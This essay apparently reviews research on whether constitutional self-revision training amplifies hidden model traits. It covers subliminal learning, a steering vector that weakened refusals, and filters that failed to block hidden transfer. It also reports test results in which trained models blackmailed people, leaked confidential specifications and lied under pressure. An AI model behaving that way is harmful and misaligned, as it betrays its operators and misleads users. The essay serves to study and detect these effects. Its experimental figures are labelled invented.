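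In the second stage, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful question, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices with DPO. Attacks on the final model succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 71% for the model before constitutional training. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point.

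Some of the final model's answers didn't end properly. In one example, it repeatedly thanked the user, invited further questions, and wished them a great day with a smiley, none of which the principles call for.

Zhang attributes the loops to the supervised stage. Many of the final revisions contained repeated emojis, and Zhang thinks the small model learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences. If so, this would be a direct example of a model learning an unstated habit from revisions and amplifying it.

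The explanation that emojis in the revisions caused the loops comes from inspecting the data, without a comparison run on revisions free of emojis. It also relies on a guess that the model generalised from repeating emojis to repeating sentences. The loops appeared in the final model, after DPO, and Zhang doesn't report whether the supervised model already had them. GPT-4o's choices could have favoured courteous endings. The model may also never have properly learned to produce the token that ends an answer, which would have forced it to keep writing after its goodbye. Zhang gives no rates for emojis in the drafts, the revisions or the final answers, so the size of any amplification is unknown.

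Zhang suggests that larger models are more robust and that the 52-billion-parameter model of 2022 didn't have this problem. But in the 2022 paper, that model gave stock reassurances, which makes the contrast less sharp, although those answers remained coherent.

In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang tested data cleaning as a remedy. Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to reduce repeated sentences to one, delete emojis and stray foreign characters, and remove cut-off endings, without adding content or making a refusal stronger or weaker. Zhang applied this to the revisions before the supervised stage and to both answers in every pair before DPO.

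The second cleaning is a sensible precaution, because the judge's preferences about emojis can't affect the model if neither answer in a pair contains one. However, the cleaner, GPT-4o-mini, may leave its own traces. Hidden transfer is less likely because GPT-4o-mini and Llama belong to different model families, but GPT-4o-mini's edits still shape how the cleaned answers end.

The loss in the supervised stage fell from about 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%, while its entropy fell only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14. Zhang concludes that cleaning made training stable and free of collapse.

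These numbers can't show that the loops are gone. Training loss measures how well a model predicts the text it is given, and a model can do this well and still loop when it writes its own answers. Zhang built tests for repeated phrases, looping endings, helpfulness and safety, but hadn't yet run them on the finished models, which was the next step. The project also didn't include a new run on uncleaned data for comparison, and its new preference set was nearly twice as large as the old one. It offers a practical way to filter out visible habits, but it hasn't yet shown that the emojis in the revisions caused the loops.

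### Models trained on descriptions of themselves

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, deliberately used a model's own writing to teach it more than its constitution contained. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving, remorseful and malicious ones. Each character's constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's describes an assistant that isn't afraid of gentle teasing.

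In the first stage, GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model from another developer, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution. It was then trained with DPO, using GLM's answers as the preferred responses and its own as the rejected ones.

In the second stage, the resulting checkpoint generated 10,000 self-reflections, a thousand for each of ten prompts. One prompt asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and another for a diary entry that "future versions of yourself" would recall. The checkpoint also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, many with little guidance about the topic. The constitution was in its system prompt throughout, but the researchers removed it before fine-tuning the checkpoint on the transcripts.

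The reflections contain many invented details. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it had eight guiding principles. Two sarcastic models discussed watching paint dry in great detail. The conversations were more varied than the reflections, and including them in the training data made the trained models' writing less prone to collapse.

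To test what the second stage added, Maiya and colleagues had the original, untrained model answer a question and then asked a trained model to say more. An ordinary first answer tempts the trained model to drop its character. A classifier tried to identify the character from the second answer, and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose with the extra stage in every model:

| Model | After the first stage | After both stages |
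|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In 75% to 88% of comparisons, a judge model also rated the answers after both stages as more coherent than those after the first stage alone. The models therefore kept to their characters more firmly than the checkpoint that had written the text. This is amplification, but of dispositions spelled out in the constitution and required by the writer's system prompt. Sharpening may also have contributed, since the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95.

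Another measurement covered traits that the constitutions mostly leave out. The researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judge then guessed the choice from the model's answer. The guesses across 25,000 answers gave each of about 150 traits a score. Training with the loving constitution spread the scores more widely, meaning the models favored some traits and avoided others more strongly. It also made the models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

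This shows that a wide range of tastes can change when a model is trained with a short constitution. The comparison spans both stages, so it doesn't show that self-written text causes the changes. GLM wrote the preferred answers for all three models, so they could have grown more similar partly because they learned from the same model.

Maiya and colleagues speculate that the self-written data helps a model learn "nuances and quirks *beyond* the original constitution". They chose this kind of data partly because of Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning. But they didn't track any particular quirk from the transcripts into the trained model. A simple start would have been to check whether the nonchalant Llama later repeated its invented acronym to users. They leave the mechanism to future experiments that vary the amount, diversity and source of the data. The models also didn't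 criticise or revise anything they wrote, so errors and inventions went into the training data unchanged.

### Unwanted answers after constitutional training

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report a side effect in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that at first seems more worrying. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses, favour America, and avoid serious harm. One version of the constitution gave no reasons for the rules, a second justified them by the constitution's own authority, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America.

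Training had three stages. The model first trained on about 25 million tokens of documents, written by Claude Opus 4.6, describing an assistant that follows the rules. It then trained on questions that gpt-oss-20b had answered with the constitution in its prompt, mixed with maths and programming problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded answers that were helpful and broke no rule. The second stage resembles critique-revision training because a related model answered the questions under written principles, but it had no critique or revision step.

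Khursheed and colleagues then gave the models eight open-ended questions used to detect emergent misalignment and sampled 25 answers to each. None of the trained models showed egregious misalignment, but the judge flagged many more answers as subtly misaligned after the reinforcement stage. The researchers also gave the models a test in which an assistant with access to a company's email can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

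| Model | Answers flagged as subtly misaligned | Harmful actions in the email test |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Rules without reasons | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Rules backed by the constitution's authority | 15.0% | 9.6% |
| Rules derived from loyalty to America | 40.5% | 3.7% |

The pro-America rule explains much of the first column. In the model with rules derived from loyalty to America, the judge tagged 74 of the 81 flagged answers as politically sensitive. One question asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, and a model trained to favor America will naturally give a partisan answer. After reading the answers, Khursheed and colleagues concluded that the judge was somewhat too strict with such views. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had rewarded support for America during training, then flagged it in the test under different instructions.

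Those 74 answers therefore mostly reflect a stated disposition. The results for the model trained on rules without reasons are harder to explain, because only 36 of its 65 flagged answers were politically sensitive. The other 29 make up 14.5% of all its answers, while only 1% of the original model's answers were flagged for any reason. The pro-America rule may account for some of these 29 too. One of the judge's categories is an AI seeking greater capabilities, and a model trained to favor America in the AI race might well give answers that fit it. But some of the 29 may be a real side effect. With only eight questions and one training run per constitution, it's hard to say how large that effect is or whether it would recur.

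The increase in harmful actions in the email test is better evidence of an unplanned change. It was statistically significant for two of the three models, and loyalty to America doesn't explain it well. The model whose rules were based on that loyalty had the smallest increase, and the models rank differently by this increase than by their flagged answers. In one case, the system prompt told the assistant to serve Chinese interests, and the model whose rules rested on the constitution's authority sent confidential technical specifications to an outside address, although its constitution told it to favour America.

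The increase may have come from how the researchers filtered the second-stage data. They discarded answers whose reasoning relied on gpt-oss-20b's built-in content policy instead of the constitution. In the email test, the original model refused to send the specifications because doing so might violate policy. The constitution's harm rule focuses on weapons, violence, crimes that injure people, and abuse, and doesn't mention trade secrets. Training may have weakened the model's tendency to consult its older, broader policy. In that case, it would have removed a useful disposition rather than amplified a bad one. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the reward may also have contributed, since the increase appeared after the reinforcement stage.

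Honesty followed a similar pattern. When pressured to state falsehoods, the models lied less after the first two stages, but their rate of lying returned almost to its original level after the third. The judge checked for honesty throughout, but only in the kinds of conversation used for training.

### When good behaviour spreads

Constitutional training can also improve behaviour far outside its examples, and the strongest evidence for this involves rewritten answers. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce Claude's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas by training Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% after training on examples written by a model that a temporary instruction had encouraged to reason about its values.

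Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on their own ethical problems gave the same benefit as a set of dilemmas 28 times as large. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broad automated assessment of misbehaviour. Since most of the benefit came from the rewriting step, the model evidently learned something more general from the revised text than how to answer those questions.

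Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs had a similar effect, together reducing the rate of blackmail in one set of experiments from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which characters set boundaries or handled self-criticism well. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which is an easier test than training with a reward that conflicts with the constitution.

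This counts against the idea that training on revised text generally makes hidden faults worse. In the setting where researchers have measured its effects most thoroughly, this training made a wide range of bad behaviour less common. Training directly on dilemmas resembling the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

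The constitution opposes all the misconduct in these tests, so the results concern dispositions it addresses. Tests for blackmail and sabotage would not detect a favourite phrase or a preference for certain names that the model picked up from the rewritten advice. If training on revised advice can improve a model's judgement in fictional corporate scenarios, it might spread a stylistic habit just as widely.

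Kutasov and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write the advice instead of the larger Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

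## What experiment would show that self-revision amplifies an unstated disposition?

No published study seems to have planted a disposition that the principles don't mention and then put the model through the full critique-and-revision loop. Africa and Mani came closest, and their set-up would need fairly few changes: written principles, a planted disposition they don't mention, and the same training for a model without that disposition.

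### Planting the trait and running the loop

If the principles concern harm, a habit of complimenting users might go along with the gentle tone of a refusal, while a habit of comparing things to gardening has no obvious connection with harm. It would be worth training each habit into a separate model before self-revision. If compliments then became more frequent and gardening comparisons didn't, the likely cause would be that compliments correlate with behavior the principles favor.

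Researchers could make the flawed model by fine-tuning an open chat model on ordinary answers, a fifth of which contain a gardening comparison. They would make the clean one by fine-tuning another copy on the same answers with the comparisons edited out. The two models would then have the same amount of training and differ in little except the trait. Most studies of subliminal learning put the trait in a system prompt, which is easier, but a real assistant's habits are in its weights.

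Attempts to plant a flaw in a model can fail, so Africa and Mani excluded models that hadn't picked it up. This is reasonable as long as researchers fix the cut-off before they see the effects of the later training.

*Beyond Preferences* provides usable critique and revision prompts, and its fine-tuning takes one pass through the data. The experiment should omit the instruction to keep revisions short and clear, because it would cut gardening comparisons for reasons unrelated to the principles. It should sample drafts and revisions at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, because a lower temperature or a cutoff would favor outputs that are already likely, which could itself change how often gardening comparisons appear.

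The flawed and clean models would each go through several versions of the training:

- Self-revision: the model critiques and rewrites its own drafts, then trains on the rewrites.
- A related reviser: another chat model built on the same pretrained model does the critiquing and rewriting.
- An outside reviser: a model from a different family does it.
- Plain self-training: the model trains on its drafts with no critique or revision. A greedy version, like Africa and Mani's control, would show what sharpening does by itself.
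- Neutral training: the model trains on the same amount of ordinary text from another source.

The experiment should also include a self-revision run with every gardening comparison deleted from the rewrites. If the habit still grew, the visible text couldn't be the whole explanation. Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), so a null result from a thousand revisions would mean little. This test should use both LoRA and full fine-tuning, because hidden transfer has often disappeared when researchers trained all the weights.

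Each repeat of the experiment should start from newly generated drafts and revisions. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used for training. Five training runs on one set of revisions would therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

### Estimating the effect

The figures in this table are invented. They give the share of test answers that contain a gardening comparison.

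| Reviser | Starting model | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Flawed | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| The model itself | Clean | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Outside model | Flawed | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Outside model | Clean | 2% | 4% | +2 |

The estimate is a difference of differences, meaning the flawed model's change minus the clean model's change:

$$(30 - 20) - (5 - 2) = 7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (22 - 20) - (4 - 2) = 0.$$

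With self-written revisions, the flawed model gains 7 points more than the clean one. With an outside reviser, the difference is zero. The clean model's 3-point rise isn't evidence that the planted trait reinforced itself, but it is worth reporting because a developer would want to know that revision adds gardening comparisons to a model nobody tampered with.

Earlier work has subtracted a control of this kind. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures transfer of a preference for bears as the rate at which a learner shows the preference minus the rate for a learner whose writer lacked it.

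The 7-point difference depends on measuring in percentage points. Self-revision multiplies the flawed model's odds of making a comparison by 1.7 and the clean model's by 2.6, so the clean model changed more by that measure. If one filter multiplied the odds equally in both models, the flawed model should have reached about 39%, and 30% would be no sign of extra growth. But if revision in both models removed 30% of existing comparisons and added one to 3.7% of the other drafts, the clean model would rise from 2% to 5% and the flawed model would fall from 20% to 17%. In that case, a rise to 30% would be very strong evidence of extra growth.

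Supervised training on revisions involves no selection, so the editing arithmetic probably describes it better. Researchers could check this by counting how often revisions add and remove the trait. They should also choose the scale in advance, although that choice matters less when comparing revisers. The odds of the trait after self-revision are 1.5 times as high as after outside revision in the flawed model, and 1.3 times as high in the clean one.

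Noise is a bigger practical problem. With 1,000 test answers from each model before and after training, sampling error alone could put the 7-point estimate anywhere from about 3 to 11. Training runs also differ from each other. The changes in sycophancy that Africa and Mani measured after self-refinement had a standard deviation of 16.8 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 45 runs of the flawed model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect, even if the clean model's change were known exactly. The standard deviation comes from 25 runs across the five smaller of their seven models, so repeated runs of a single model should vary less.

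### Transfer ratios

A ratio makes it easier to compare experiments whose flaws start at different levels. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used a steering vector to weaken a model's refusals. The steered model answered up to 1,000 harmless requests, and they fine-tuned an ordinary copy on the answers. A control copy trained on the unsteered model's answers to the same requests. They then counted unsafe responses to 100 harmful requests and computed

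$$\tau = \frac{\text{learner's rate} - \text{control learner's rate}}{\text{steered writer's rate} - \text{unsteered writer's rate}}.$$

A $\tau$ of 0 means no transfer and 1 means complete transfer. At the strongest steering, the Qwen2.5-7B writer gave unsafe responses to 92 requests when steered and 4 when unsteered. The learner gave unsafe responses to 60 and the control learner to 6, so $\tau = 54/88 \approx 0.61$. Llama-2-7B reached 0.32, but 19% of the steered writer's outputs at that strength were degenerate. At the next strength down, only 1% were degenerate, and $\tau$ was 0.25.

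The ratio is unreliable when the denominator is small. At the weakest steering, Qwen's writer and its learner each gave one more unsafe response than before, so $\tau = 1.00$, apparently complete transfer, based on only two responses. König and colleagues also relied on a single judge model. They removed broken answers from the training data but did not screen it for signs of the trait, so some of the transfer may have come from signs visible in the text.

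In the invented experiment, the same arithmetic gives $(30-5)/(20-2) \approx 1.4$ for self-revision and $(22-4)/(20-2) = 1$ for the outside reviser. The flawed learner has the trait from the start, so here a ratio of 1 means the gap between the flawed and clean models stayed the same, and a ratio above 1 means training widened it.

### Reading the results

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
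| The flawed model gains more than the clean one, but only with self-written revisions | Self-revision amplified the planted trait |
| The flawed model gains more than the clean one with every reviser | Something in the drafts or the revision request strengthens the trait, whoever revises |
| The flawed and clean models gain equally | The principles or the revision request evoke the trait, or any fine-tuning does |
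| Plain self-training produces the same gain as self-revision | Sampling or the training settings caused it, and revision added nothing |
| The gain survives deletion of the trait from the revisions, and occurs with self-written or related text but not with outside text | A hidden signal carries the trait |
| The gain appears with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning | The effect depends on how the model learns, and may not occur in a developer's own training |
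| A clean model trained on the flawed model's revisions rises toward 20% but not past it | Transfer, without amplification |
| No arm changes much | Any amplification is smaller than the experiment could detect |

Real results would probably be less clear. A related reviser might produce a gain between those of the other two revisers, for example, because it shares both a pretrained ancestor and some habits with the model. Comparing its revisions with the drafts would show how much of the gain came from visible habits.

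### Rival explanations

Principles can encourage a trait without naming it. A principle that asks for vivid explanations, for example, might lead any model to make gardening comparisons. The clean model controls for most of this effect. Researchers can check for the rest by putting the principles in the clean model's prompt, without any training, and counting the gardening comparisons it makes. They could also repeat the experiment with a second, unrelated set of principles.

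Fine-tuning also shifts traits unrelated to the training data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained models on text from writers with no planted preference and found that the models' favourite animals still changed, in no consistent direction. The probabilities of animals that a model already favoured shifted most. The correlation between an animal's starting probability and its later fluctuation was 0.83 for training on maths reasoning and 0.87 for number lists. So even without amplification, a flawed model that starts at 20% will probably drift further than a clean one that starts at 2%. The neutral training arm measures this drift in both models.

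Neutral training would also show how much safety the models lose from fine-tuning of any kind, a control that Africa and Mani's study lacked. If the planted trait were ill will, researchers would need this control to attribute a rise in ill will to self-revision.

Self-revision may amplify a trait other than the planted one. For example, a model trained to make gardening comparisons might start making cooking comparisons instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) recommends a matrix that records how each trait in the writer affects every trait in the learner, because testing only for the writer's own trait can miss effects on other traits.

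Judges add their own errors, so a word count is the safest measure where the trait allows one, though it needs checking. Vo and colleagues had a person and a panel of seven language models review 340 decisions by their keyword test for owls. The person agreed with all 340, and the panel's majority agreed with 339.

Accurately counting how often a model names something may not show how the model feels about it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained models on number lists written by other models that had been told to love cats or to hate them. When asked what animal they loved, the models trained on the cat-lovers' lists named a cat 42% of the time, and those trained on the cat-haters' lists did so 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. Because the first two rates were so close, the trained models seem to have mostly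 picked up cats as a topic rather than an attitude toward them.

A measure of a behaviour such as sycophancy has to separate it from a general tendency to say yes. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl measures how much more often a model agrees with false claims after training, then subtracts the same change for true claims, so a model that simply says yes more often scores zero.

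Madl also had a model from a separate family judge open-ended answers, and included a learner trained only to be noncommittal. When the trait was contradicting the user, the judge scored the noncommittal learner as about as contrarian as the learner being tested for that trait, because both agreed less with true claims. Without the noncommittal learner, the judge's scores would have looked like good evidence that the trait had transferred.

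Incoherent or longer answers can also inflate the count. Researchers could score coherence separately, recount the trait among coherent answers only, and report comparisons per thousand words as well as per answer. Starting the trait at 20% leaves plenty of room for it to increase, but also planting it at 5% and 50% would show whether growth depends on the starting level.

Training can attach a trait to a particular system prompt. Vo and colleagues tested their models under the prompt used in training, an empty prompt, and one that identified the model as ChatGPT. Running these three tests before and after self-revision would show whether the trait had become more common overall or had only moved from one prompt to another.

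### Finding the change in the weights

If self-revision amplified the trait, researchers could strengthen the causal claim by finding the responsible change in the weights and undoing it. Activation probes, like those Vo and colleagues used to study a preference for owls, need a model known to have the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, STIFLE, that doesn't need such a model.

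STIFLE relies on a writer's trait affecting all its text in much the same way, while the skills a learner needs vary from task to task. One writer produces $m$ datasets, and researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change, and $S$ the covariance matrix that records how the changes vary across datasets. The estimated trait direction is

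$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

If the directions vary independently, this means dividing each direction's average by its variance. Suppose the trait's average push is 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's is 5 with a variance of 4. The plain average points mostly toward the skill, by 5 to 1. After the division, the trait's value is 100 and the skill's is 1.25, so the estimate points almost entirely toward the trait.

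Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true direction under three main assumptions. The trait must appear more consistently than any shared skill, its strength must not vary with those skills, and the effects specific to each task must roughly cancel out.

They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of people's names, code and summaries of news stories. For each task they evaluated, they computed the direction from the other nine and used it to edit the held-out model:

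$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\hat u.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes everything the update contributed along $\hat u$. In the paper's main results, for owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 always removed the learned preference while largely preserving task performance.

To find out what an unknown direction represents, they raised $\alpha$ much further. Between about 5 and 8, the models mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Their task performance had already dropped sharply at these values, and at higher ones they produced nonsense. An $\alpha$ above 1 reverses the original push along $\hat u$, but the models mentioned the animal again, both when asked about their favourite animals and when asked about their least favourite. So the test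 seems better at revealing what a trait is about than the model's attitude to it.

These experiments all used small LoRA updates to one model, with traits that came from the same system prompt on every task. Egan and colleagues didn't test traits that appear only in certain situations. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find.

That last problem could be serious in critique-revision training. Every dataset would come from the same revision procedure, so the most consistent change might just be greater harmlessness, which the principles are meant to produce. Varying the principles across datasets would help. So would computing the direction for the clean model and comparing the two.

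In same-checkpoint training, the weight changes start from the flawed model, so a direction they share would represent growth in the trait rather than the trait as first planted. If removing that direction brought the flawed model's rate from 30% back to 20%, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, that would be much stronger causal evidence than the before-and-after rates alone.

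Amjith and colleagues offer a simpler tool, the weight lens, which needs only one trained model and its original. It scores each candidate word $w$ by how strongly the LoRA update writes along that word's direction $\hat\tau_w$ in the original model:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m\rVert^2,$$

where the sum covers the weight matrices that write to the model's running internal state. Among 12,688 English words, the hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 learners and in the top ten for all of them. The favourite-animal or favourite-colour question was a much weaker guide. Ranking 30 possible answers by how much their probability had risen put the right one first for only 5 learners.

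The lens ranks some word first even when a learner has no trait, so Amjith and colleagues calibrated it on ten neutral learners. The calibrated lens perfectly separated learners with a trait from those without one. It should work for an interest in gardening, which has an obvious name, but probably less well for a taste for long sentences, which doesn't.

Internal evidence of this kind can appear even when there is no behavioural evidence. Blank and colleagues found that learners always acquired the writer's steering vector, even for traits that never appeared in their answers. But this also means that a positive internal result can't replace a behavioural test.

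### Holding the learner back

Another way to test a cause is to block it. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose liminal training, which penalises a model early in fine-tuning for moving away from its starting point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{start}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big),$$

where the first term is the ordinary training loss and the second compares the next-token probabilities of the starting model and the current one. In their main experiments, $\lambda$ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

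One experiment trained five open models on text from writers that loved a particular animal. When the text was number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming that animal by 3.0 points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When the text was worked maths solutions, the increases were 3.32 and 0.85 points. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training, although Llama-3-8B's gain was 7.3 points smaller with liminal training.

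The timing of the penalty mattered. In another experiment, a small Qwen model learned maths from solutions written in French. Averaged over training, it answered English questions in French 74.6% of the time. With liminal training, the rate stayed at its original 5.5%, partly due to language detector errors. When the penalty applied only in the last pass, the rate was 39.1%.

Applied to self-revision, liminal training would show whether early drift is necessary for the trait to grow, but not how the trait is transmitted. The French was visible in the training text, so the penalty blocks open imitation as well as hidden signals. The penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point, including its flaws, so at best the flawed model would stay at 20%. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so there is no evidence yet that the method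 works on a trait that serious.

### What developers could check

Developers often rely on filtering, and it is worth doing. Deleting every gardening comparison prevents the model from learning the trait from visible examples, which is probably the main way revised prose transmits it. But passing the filter is weak evidence that a model trained on the remaining text will be free of the trait.

Egan and colleagues had animal-loving models summarise news stories, discarded any summary that named the animal, and then used GPT-4.1 to remove subtler references. After identical filtering, models trained on the whale-loving model's summaries chose whales almost 100% of the time, while those trained on the giraffe-loving model's summaries showed no increase in choosing giraffes.

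Madl tested a published blocklist of 403 offensive terms. The learner got no direct training signal about the 55 single-token terms on the list, yet five of them, all words the writer favoured, became between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as likely as before. This is a harsher test of a blocklist than ordinary fine-tuning, because the learner was trained on the writer's probabilities for all the other tokens, including close relatives of the blocked terms, rather than only on the text the writer produced.

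Examining the data with a model's internals may not help either. Hadley and Gultepe compared a model's activations on 512 number lists from a steered writer with those on 512 ordinary lists and found no sign of the hidden animal. Gradients from the steered writer's lists revealed it only partly. Neither method worked on lists from a prompted writer.

Checking the trained model is more promising, though how well it works depends on the trait. Madl compared learners with 30 placebo learners, whose writers had no trait, and looked for tokens whose probability had risen unusually far. For traits tied to a single token, this scan separated affected learners from placebos almost perfectly. It worked much less well for sycophancy, which passed to learners at 63% of the writer's strength even though the training gave no direct signal about words of agreement or correction. The scan detected a change,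 but no single token accounted for it, so there was nothing specific to remove. A developer who scanned for overused words might therefore catch another verbal habit like "goblin" but miss a growing tendency to flatter.

The most useful practice would be to keep the comparisons that the experiment needs. Before training, a developer can count how often known habits appear in a sample of drafts and revisions, which takes little work and shows whether revision is adding any of them. Training a small control model on unrevised drafts would then show which changes come from revision. If a habit does grow, the developer could try an early penalty on drift, an outside reviser or a restart from the initial model, any of which might slow it, and repeat the count to see which works.
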